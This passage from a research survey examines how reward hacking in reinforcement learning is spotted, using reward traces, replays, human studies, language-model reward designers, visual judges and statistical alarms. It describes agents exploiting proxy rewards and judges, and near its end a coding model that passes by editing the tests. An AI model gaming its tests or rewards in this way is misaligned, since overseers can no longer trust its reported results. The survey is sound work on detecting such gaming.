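With σ at 0.5, drifting at 0.2 m/s still earns 0.85 of the maximum reward, and drifting at 0.05 m/s earns 0.99. The curve is so flat near zero that any small benefit from moving, such as easier balance, outweighs the lost reward. A trace of this component would stay close to its maximum and show no obvious fault. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed, active only when the command was zero. At 0.05 m/s the penalty is 0.075, about seven times the reward lost under the original term if that term has a weight of 1. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

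Bora also tried to teach the robot to lift one leg by rewarding it for following a reference motion. The average error across joints was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, far below the 0.25 limit for advancing to a harder stage. But the hip meant to lift the leg missed its target by about 1 radian, or 59°, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. The average was still low because the other joints barely had to move and so had small errors.

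A separate measure of foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target during training, but only because random exploration tipped the foot onto its toe. Without exploration, the foot didn't rise at all. Bora changed the measure to count height only when the foot carried almost no weight. For this reason, it is best to turn off exploration in replays, or at least to know whether it was on.

Seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration each improved the quantity they targeted, but none got the foot off the ground. The reference motion was impossible because it put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of its supporting foot. Bora corrected the pose and fed the motion directly into the joint targets, and the foot then stayed clear of the ground for the whole motion. All these results come from simulation with a single training seed, so they show that such faults occur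 but not how often.

### What purpose-built tools have found

In nearly all of these cases, people found the fault using a score, a video or ordinary measurements. Interactive visual tools have helped researchers revise reward settings, but there are few published accounts of such a tool exposing a hack that nobody suspected. Saldanha and colleagues used ReLVis to find strategies and unstable training, and Kalra and colleagues claim only that RLInspect "can potentially help" to improve an algorithm.

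The nearest counterexamples come from language-model training and involve automated analysis instead of linked plots. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a system that checks a search agent's episodes for possible reward hacking and compares successful episodes with failed ones. Its developers used the findings to refine their reward functions.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how agents changed during training, using a sparse autoencoder, a method for finding recurring patterns in a neural network's activity. One pattern corresponded to sending the same message more than once, which didn't surprise the researchers because the reward function gave 0.02 points per message. But when they investigated by hand, they found that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A display that highlighted only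 rewarded steps would have missed the diary entries, although they probably came from the same habit.

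## How well people identify a wrong objective

Published reward hacks are all cases that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often people miss one. To measure that, researchers need to show viewers agents whose objectives only the researchers know.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

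| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 per energy pill and per ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 per step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 per step alive |

They then asked 100 people, recruited online, which goal an agent was pursuing at a given moment in a game. Each person answered four questions with each of four displays: a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, a plot and written summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing the agent's next action, and a saliency map. Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

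| Display | Correct | Confident answers, out of 400 | Confident answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

With the reward plot, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but managed only about 30% on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign of the numbers. To tell the others apart, they had to work out what each reward function would look like on a plot. For example, the survival agent's forecast should be a smooth line starting near 0.5, while rewards for energy pills and ghosts should be rarer. Few people seem to have worked this out. Only nine of the 100 got three or four answers right with the reward plot,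 compared with 44 with the video and about five expected from guessing.

The video worked best for the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the hunter. The two goals lead to partly similar play, so a short clip may not show which one the agent is pursuing. A proxy reward and the intended objective can overlap in the same way, which makes a hack hard to recognise from behaviour alone.

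Towers and colleagues tested each display by itself, so the results don't show how well people would do with a reward plot next to a replay. The plot also showed the rewards the agent expected rather than those it had received. Some participants found the instructions or displays confusing. The survey had no attention checks after the opening stages, so careless answers may have lowered the scores.

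The task also differs from an engineer's. Engineers normally know the reward function, so they don't have to guess it. They have to decide whether the resulting behaviour is what they wanted, and they do this without a list of four possible answers.

### Labelled rewards next to a picture

The study of reward bars by Septon and colleagues came closer to testing a combined display. Some participants saw a still image of the game next to bars showing each component's expected reward. The others saw short videos of the same kinds of moments, without bars, and did worse.

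In the study by Towers and colleagues, these bars helped more than the reward plot, probably because they had labels. A tall bar marked "change lane" shows which reward matters, whereas viewers of an unlabelled forecast have to infer it from size and timing. This is a reason to plot reward components separately, although the task suited the bars particularly well.

### Confidence and accuracy

In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, people were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were right. With the description of the next action, the 48 very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was right only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones. The video's five very unconfident answers were an exception, since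 four of them were correct.

People's opinions of the displays were also a poor guide to how much the displays helped them. They rated their understanding at 3.50 out of 5 with the next-action description and 3.56 with the video, although the video nearly doubled their accuracy. Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars improved people's answers in the driving task without making people more confident or satisfied.

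This weakens the evidence from surveys that ask whether a display seems helpful, including the favourable ratings for Vizarel. In daily work, it also means that an engineer who feels sure after watching a few replays has little reason to look further. Spending longer may not help much. Participants who took more time over the Ms. Pac-Man questions were only slightly more accurate. The best of the 100 participants got nine of 16 right.

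### How experts write rewards

Most of these participants were members of the public, and specialists might do better. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small task called Hungry-Thirsty.

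The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It becomes hungry again on any step when it doesn't eat, and it can't eat while thirsty. Each step has a 10% chance of making it thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Giving 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping. 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

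Booth and colleagues traced most of these errors to a habit of judging states one at a time. While thinking aloud, 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
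| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 |

The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance in the smaller of the two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 2.7 points on the way there and about 10 while it eats for ten steps, then loses 9 walking back thirsty, for a total of about 3.7 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps and drinking whenever it gets thirsty earns about 5. If the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food, the trip earns even less than 3.7.

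The marker robot's reward had the same kind of fault. A plot of cumulative reward next to the agent's position would show the agent collecting points at the water while it went hungry. Booth and colleagues suggest that displays of reward components might help experts, but they did not test one.

One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. The function failed when the food and water were farthest apart.

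### Rewards that suit one algorithm

In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the reward and tried again. The final reward may work only with the algorithm and settings used in those trials, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least for the easier placements. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier abandoned a reward function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's abandoned function kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one of these algorithms, compared with 0.2 steps for the submitted one.

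This test sets a rather low bar for overfitting. It ignores which algorithms participants chose, so a final reward may count as overfit even if it worked well with those algorithms. Each participant also had several abandoned rewards and three algorithms, so there were many chances for an abandoned reward to beat the final one.

A larger experiment without human participants supports the concern. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8, and each time ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One reward function kept agents fed for about 6 steps per episode at 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

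A replay of a trained agent tests the reward function and the training together, so good behaviour doesn't show that the reward function would work with another algorithm.

### Scoring a reward against ranked episodes

Designers can avoid some of this dependence on training by ranking a set of recorded episodes themselves and checking whether the returns put them in the same order. The score from −1 to 1 that Muslimani and colleagues proposed for this purpose is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

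$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.

Muslimani and colleagues add a risky driver to the earlier comparison of arriving (10), staying parked (0) and crashing (−50). This driver arrives nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time, for an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the risky driver above a parked car, but most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, and there are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

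Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners on the Hungry-Thirsty task. Participants compared two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better matched an expert's preferences. They could always consult the expert's ranking of 12 episodes and watch the videos. The "expert" was a formula that ranked episodes by how long the agent stayed fed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function performed better.

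| Help provided | Correct choices | Workload, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Alignment score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Alignment score and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Without help, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One participant said it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Another said the episodes contained all the necessary information, but working through them on paper would be slow.

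The plot in this study had one line per episode, joining the episode's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward function's ranking. It did not show reward over time. Most participants liked having the plot, and one said it showed which episodes were out of order. But each person made four choices, so the difference between 93% and 95% accuracy is about one choice in 44, which is too small to show that the plot improved accuracy.

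### Why the unaided choices were hard

In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward function stayed fed for fewer than two of the 200 steps, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better one. All 11 of the worse functions gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and none of the better ones did. Someone who knew about this flaw could have answered nearly every question correctly.

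However, some of the worse functions may have been correct but hard to learn from. One of them, used in four of the pairs, gives 0.2 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for not being hungry, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water can earn at most 40 points in 200 steps. In one layout that Muslimani and colleagues analysed, an ideal agent is fed for about 96 steps, so it would earn at least 91 points. The right behaviour therefore earns far more in that layout, but agents trained on this function stayed fed for an average of only 1.6 steps. The study therefore tested both whether people could recognise a wrong objective and whether they could predict the results of training.

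### Where the alignment score can mislead

The score depends on which episodes the designers rank. Suppose the marker robot's designers rank four episodes. In the first, the robot drives to the goal. In the others, it stops at 6 m, stops at 3 m, or never moves, and the episode runs until time is up. The returns are 32, 0, −5 and −10. The designers want this order, so the score is a perfect 1.

Now they add the looping run and rank it just above the robot that never moves, but its return of 40 is the highest. Their ranking and the returns now disagree on three of the ten pairs, so the score drops to 0.4. The marker reward was already faulty, but the fault didn't show in the score until someone included an episode that exploited it.

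Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing episodes with clearly different behaviour. They generated theirs with partly trained agents, and found that scores from 12 episodes correlated at 0.83 with scores from 1,200. This suggests that a few episodes can be enough in a simple task if they cover the important behaviours.

### Tuning weights with and without the score

Picking the better of two rewards is easier than designing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Every participant could watch 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. After each change to the weights, they saw each clip's new return, so they could check whether the better landing scored higher. Six participants also saw the alignment score.

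Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it (p = 0.042). Agents trained on the task's standard reward always landed there. The groups were so small that one person's result could greatly change the average. In the group without the score, which had five people, the standard error was also 20 percentage points. That is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never worked.

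Most people without the score failed, even though they had videos and returns for the same episodes. Each return covered a whole clip, so it didn't show which moments earned the points. The score made the task less tiring, but participants who had it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

### Faults that video can and cannot show

In some tasks, even a careful viewer can't see the quantity that matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise reward functions. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of simulated robots and rated how fully each robot completed its task. They didn't know which method had produced each clip. Their ratings matched the benchmarks' own scores to very different degrees:

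| Benchmark | Typical task | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Pressing a button, opening a drawer | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Moving or balancing a simple robot | 0.57 |
| Assistax | Feeding a patient, scratching an itch | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | Walking, crawling | 0.26 |

The low figures for Assistax and HumanoidBench have nearly opposite explanations. In Assistax, the raters were too generous. Their ratings averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark score was 0.24. The arm often reached the patient in a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. Force is also hard to see. One robot scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching an itch, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A plot of contact force would have shown this immediately.

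In HumanoidBench, the raters' average score was 0.10, much lower than the benchmark's 0.33, and here they had noticed a real fault. Robots could earn high rewards for walking and crawling without doing either in any normal sense. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the return that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers confirmed the fault with scripts that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

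When a viewer disagrees with a score, the disagreement is worth investigating, but either could be wrong. A viewer can see that hopping backwards isn't walking, and a force plot can show that a gentle-looking movement would injure someone. These examples are a good reason to display both the movement and the plot.

The raters' confidence was again only a rough guide to their accuracy. Their high-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 for medium confidence and 0.27 for low confidence, and the margins of error overlapped. Checking only the ratings that people felt unsure about would miss many mistakes. The raters also agreed much more closely about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). These figures are tentative because there were only two raters, both involved in the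 research.

### How far the results apply to engineers

The experiments are fairly strong evidence against relying on unaided visual inspection. Members of the public often misread an agent's goal. Practitioners with videos and a ranked list often chose the worse reward, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The most successful aids did part of the comparison for the viewer, by labelling the rewards or by counting how often the returns disagreed with a person's ranking.

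How much working engineers would benefit is much less certain. The two studies of alignment scores had 11 participants each, and the work on expert reward design used a single toy task. Participants in the larger surveys had no need to understand the agents and only a few minutes to learn each display. An engineer who has spent months with a robot knows what normal behaviour looks like, which should help, but may also have grown used to its faults.

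The experts who used VISITOR could view rewards linked to replays, but the study gave them no deliberately wrong objective to find. A direct test would give engineers the intended objective and a mix of sound and faulty agents. Some engineers would see only the reward traces, some only the replays, and some both in linked views. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as faults found, because engineers using a display that made every agent look suspicious would flag every hack but couldn't tell faulty agents from sound ones.

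## AI models that read traces and replays

An engineer who finds a faulty reward component in a replay still has to rewrite the reward function, retrain the agent and watch it again. Since 2023, researchers have used AI models to do more of this work. Early systems gave a language model only summary numbers for each component. Some newer ones also show the replay to a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text and answers in text.

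### Revising a reward from statistics alone

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked it to write a reward function with named components. They sampled 16 functions, trained a policy on each, and kept the one whose policy did best on a separate measure of the task, such as whether a cabinet door had opened. GPT-4 then received a report on that function and wrote 16 revised versions. Each search ran for five rounds.

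The report was a text version of the component charts that engineers watch during training. It listed each component's value at regular intervals, its maximum, mean and minimum, and the success rate. The prompt also gave rules of thumb for interpreting these numbers. The model should rewrite the whole function if success stayed near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changed, because the agent couldn't optimise it, and rescale any component that was much larger than the others.

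Eureka's final rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. When GPT-4 was given only the task score, without the component values, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. The component statistics were useful, but GPT-4 was never shown what the robot did.

The rules can therefore lead to the wrong diagnosis. Bora's humanoid crept forwards when it should have stood still, yet its speed-matching reward stayed close to the maximum. Under Eureka's rule, this flat line would mean that the agent couldn't learn that reward component, when it was already collecting almost all of the reward available.

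Reward subtotals would also suggest a poor fix for the marker robot that circles until step 68 and then drives to the goal. The robot always succeeds, and its largest subtotal is the 36 points from markers, so scaling down that component seems the obvious change. Halving the reward per touch would still leave circling ahead of the intended run, by 38 points to 29. Rewarding only the first touch of each marker would work better, and this fix is easy to think of after seeing the robot circle.

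Ma, Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the statistics with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting gait and the best automatically designed one. Most preferred the one shaped by the comments, although it was a little slower. In later systems, a model writes such comments.

### Adding the replay

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, kept Eureka's cycle of writing, training and revising, but had GPT-5 look at the episodes. Their system works as follows:

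1. GPT-5 reads the instruction, the simulator code and an image of the scene, and divides the task into about five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes four or eight candidate reward functions, depending on the benchmark. Each component has a range from 0 to 1 before weighting.
3. The program trains a policy on each candidate and records three episodes, saving the video and the value of every component.
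4. GPT-5 scores each subtask in each episode as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
5. The program keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, then revises the reward code for the next of five rounds.

In symbols, the average for candidate n over K episodes and J subtasks is

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}$$

Unlike Eureka, the system doesn't need a coded measure of success to choose between candidates.

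The scoring prompt is essentially a linked view, with the step number, component values and image together. GPT-5 has to describe the behaviour before scoring it, look for unintended ways of completing a subtask, and cite component values at particular steps. However, each query holds only 20 images, or one every 25 steps when spread over a 500-step episode, so a quick kick could fall between two of them.

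Other projects have built similar loops. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), one model is given the reward terms and their weights and critiques a video of a simulated body, and another edits the reward code. Krafton AI's *Prompt2Policy* combines a video judge with a judge written in code, and includes a dashboard where people can view training curves and replays. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, use behavioural evidence to revise the policy directly. They point out that a score of 0.45 doesn't show whether an agent got stuck in a loop or did well 19 times out of 20 and then failed badly.

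### The robot that leaned on the box

One task for Reward Design Agent was to make a simulated humanoid walk to a box, stand behind it, place both hands on it and push it to a target. In an early episode, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its upper body against it.

GPT-5 gave the hand-placement subtask a score of 0.5. It described the leaning and cited a hand-contact reward of 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. Its diagnosis was that the rewards for moving the box had overshadowed the reward for using the hands. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box, and changed the reward for moving the box forward to

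$$r_{\text{forward}} = \left(1 - e^{-\max(v,\,0)}\right)\min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here v is the speed of the box towards the target, and c is the contact score of each hand. At 0.4 m/s, the first factor is 0.33, so the robot receives a reward of 0.03 if the worse hand has a contact score of 0.1, and 0.30 if both hands score 0.9. GPT-5 also made the reward for bringing the box closer to the target depend on both hands in the same way.

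On this task, success reached 1.0 early in the search, while the robot was still leaning on the box. Alignment, a separate rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction, was only 0.30 at that point. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, whose robot threw the box.

The name "hand contact" is misleading, because the code measures where the hands are, not whether they touch anything. In the revised version, the score depends mainly on the distance d from the middle of the box's rear face and falls roughly as e^(−5d). Hands held 10 cm from that point without touching the box would score about 0.6 each, while palms planted firmly on the box 40 cm apart would score only about 0.36. A robot might therefore push with its body while keeping its hands near the right spot. GPT-5 read the low values as weak contact. The numbers alone couldn't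 establish that, but the images did show the robot leaning.

In another example, a robot arm that had to plug in a charger held it in front of the socket until time ran out. GPT-5 detected that the position reward had levelled off at about 0.72 and that the robot never received the 10-point insertion bonus. It concluded that the robot had little incentive to push further.

Whether the reward was wrong or the training was poor depends on what happened after a success. The logged rewards for gripping, lifting, position and angle add up to about 2.7 points per step. If the robot received these amounts, a long stretch of hovering was worth about 53 points at the discount factor of 0.95. If insertion ended the episode, hovering was the better policy and the reward was wrong. If the episode continued, the robot could have collected the bonus as well, and training had failed to find that better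 policy.

GPT-5's new code added a reward that rises steeply over the last centimetre, which fits its analysis. But the published notes on the revision describe a different failure, in which the robot aligned the plug while still far from the socket. Models' explanations, like people's, need to be checked against the trace.

### How much the replay helped

Lee and colleagues compared their system with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own reward functions. Their system and Eureka both used GPT-5. GPT-4.1 rated alignment from videos, and each benchmark's own code measured success.

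| Tasks | Source of reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Benchmark | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Benchmark | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The replay made little difference on the tabletop tasks, perhaps because there are fewer strange ways to pick up a cube than to move a box across a room. On the humanoid tasks, it improved how the robots behaved but not how often they succeeded.

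The researchers also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and box tasks:

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Continuing from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Adding visual analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adding subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Almost all of the gain in alignment came with the visual analysis. This is the most direct evidence that replays help a model revise rewards, although it comes from two tasks with three training seeds each.

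The full system needed several attempts at each repair as well as a diagnosis. With only one candidate reward per round, its alignment was 0.46 and its success rate was 0.20. Every candidate requires a new training run, and a complete search took 240 to 360 GPU hours for one humanoid task.

### Another model as the judge

The alignment figures come entirely from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy four times. The comparison favours Reward Design Agent, which selects rewards by a visual score, while Eureka selects them by task success. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because it differs from the model in their system. The two models may still make the same mistakes, and behaviour that both wrongly judged correct would count as an improvement.

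The scale is also unclear. According to the paper, the scores are 1-to-5 ratings divided by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet it reports 0.08 for the benchmark's reward on the box task. If the researchers instead subtracted 1 and divided by 4, the humanoid averages of 0.70 and 0.47 correspond to ratings of 3.8 and 2.9.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's judgements with people's. GPT-4o wrote rewards for agents in the racing video game. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained agents in pairs, judging which better followed the instruction to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Ten people who knew the game judged pairs from the same set, without knowing which reward had produced which agent.

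| Judge and evidence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1, recorded data and video | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1, recorded data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1, video only | 63.0% |

Given both video and numerical records of the car's states and actions, the model agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with one another. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Most of the model's agreement came from the records, and video added less than three percentage points. The records can show a collision or a trip off the track more clearly than video does.

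Choosing the better agent seems to have been easier for the models than explaining what to fix. All ten final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and time off the track when a person commented on the best agent after each round, but only three did when a language model wrote the comments. The person may have been better at diagnosing faults, but could also add detail about what "good sportsmanship" meant, which the instruction left vague.

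The same system used the model's choices to calculate a version of Muslimani and colleagues' alignment score, so that it could discard bad rewards before training. The score needed about 100 comparisons before it was clearly better than guessing at predicting the model's preferred agent. The main experiment collected ten comparisons in each of four rounds, so this filter probably contributed little.

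### Training against a visual judge

Some vision-language models make simple mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to open a drawer but never grasped the handle, so the drawer stayed shut. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes similar errors, in which models miss brief events, misjudge objects that are partly out of view, and give credit when a robot is close to the goal but hasn't reached it.

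Such mistakes matter more when the judge's score is the reward. *SOLE-R1* reports that when general-purpose models provided the reward, most failures were reward hacks, in which agents learned behaviour that looked successful to the judge but wasn't.

A rise in task success can hide reward hacking. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a visual reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

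Robometer had seemed accurate beforehand. If one picks a success and a failure at random, it gives the success a higher score 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures, the figure is only 54%. These made up about 17% of all failures before training, so their effect on the average was small:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The corresponding figure for all other failures is 0.91. Most of these failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Training turned some of these low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer episodes, because both scored higher.

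Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs no training. An engineer sorts the initial policy's episodes by outcome and compares each group's average score with that of the episodes it could replace. If a bad outcome scores higher than those episodes, it is likely to become more common. This prediction was correct in all nine studies where they tried it. Their repair was to score the video again with every object the instruction didn't mention put back in its original place. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1.

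Reward Design Agent is less exposed to this problem because its policies train on reward code, never on GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 chooses among about 40 reward functions per humanoid task, which leaves far fewer chances to find GPT-5's mistakes than thousands of training episodes would. Some risk remains because the system keeps whichever policy GPT-5 judges best. The models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

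### Numerical alarms

Calculating statistics on a reward trace takes much less compute than showing every episode to a vision-language model. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors that work this way and tested them on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and custom tasks. Three experts had labelled these episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them.

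Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of hacks that set off an alarm.

| What the alarm looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Changed ratio of proxy to true reward | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Falling correlation between proxy and true reward | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Unusual sequences of actions | 77.6% | 81.2% |
| Scores far outside the normal range | 75.1% | 79.8% |
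| Reward traces with unusual statistics | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Interference with the reward code | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| All six combined | 78.4% | 81.7% |

A simple threshold on the ratio of proxy to true reward did much worse, with a precision of 42.3% and a recall of 65.1%. The combined system detected hacks an average of 12.3 episodes after they began.

The correlation alarm compares the proxy with the true reward over 50 steps at a time and goes off if the correlation is more than 0.5 below its expected value. For the marker robot, an engineer could compare cumulative reward with distance covered. In the intended run, the two rise together, so the correlation is close to 1. In the looping run, reward keeps climbing while the robot stays between 2 and 2.5 m, so the correlation is close to zero. Per-step values wouldn't work because progress in the intended run is the same at every step, and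 correlation with a constant is undefined.

This alarm will miss some hacks, because Pan and colleagues found that a proxy can still correlate well with the true reward after an agent has learned to exploit it. Its baseline also comes from the early part of training, so a hack present from the start could pass as normal.

The two alarms that compare proxy and true reward need a true objective that a program can measure, which designers often lack. The alarm for unusual traces needs only the reward, but unusual episodes aren't necessarily hacks. Shihab and colleagues set its threshold at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores in the training data, so it would flag a tenth of those episodes even if none contained a hack.

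False alarms also become a bigger problem when hacks are rare. The combined figures imply that about 6% of sound episodes set off an alarm. If only 10 episodes in 1,000 were hacks, the system would catch about 8 of them and raise about 60 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 78% to about 12%.

A later version of this work, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter et al., 2026), extends the approach to language models. It reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labelled examples. Tracking the correlation between proxy and true quality worked in both RL and language models without modification.

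Even at 12% precision, the alarms could help an engineer choose which replays to examine. The engineer would have about 68 flagged episodes to check instead of 1,000, and could first give those episodes and their component traces to a vision-language model.

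## Reward traces in language-model training

When a language model learns to write code, its environment consists of text, files and tools. An action is a message or a tool call, such as a command that runs tests, and the state is the conversation and files so far. The transcript is therefore the natural way to view the state, since there are no joint angles to plot or gait to film.

The reward components change as well. In coding tasks they are usually test results and checks on the format of the answer. In open-ended writing they may be items on a rubric, a list of written criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each answer. *SearchArt*, whose agent answers questions by searching the web, adds up three components:

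$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}}$$

The outcome term measures the correctness of the final answer, using fixed rules where possible and a judge otherwise. The format term is 1 if every tool call was valid and 0 otherwise. The turn term depends on the fraction of its allowed turns the agent used. It rises from −1 for stopping immediately to 1 for a moderate number of turns, then falls back to −1 for using them all.

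The turn term rewards length regardless of what the turns contain, so an agent could raise it by repeating a search. Plotting behaviour over training helps catch this sort of problem. SearchArt's developers plotted the number and proportion of valid tool calls separately for different kinds of episode. They found that in many episodes that reached the length limit, the agent had repeated searches that returned little, and that the search tools were not the cause. They added a penalty for redundant searches rather than excluding every overlong episode from training, which would also have discarded the useful ones.

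### One score for the whole transcript

These rewards usually arrive together, after the last message. The reward trace of a single episode is then flat until a spike at the end, and it doesn't show which action earned the reward.

The training algorithm has no better information. SearchArt uses a common kind of algorithm in which the model attempts each problem several times. For each attempt i in a group of G, the algorithm calculates an advantage:

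$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing all the visible tests and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. It makes four attempts at a problem, all correctly formatted. Two pass the tests and earn 1.1, and two fail and earn 0.1. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each passing attempt and −1 for each failing one. If the model passed one of those attempts by editing the tests, training reinforces the edit as much as the legitimate solution.

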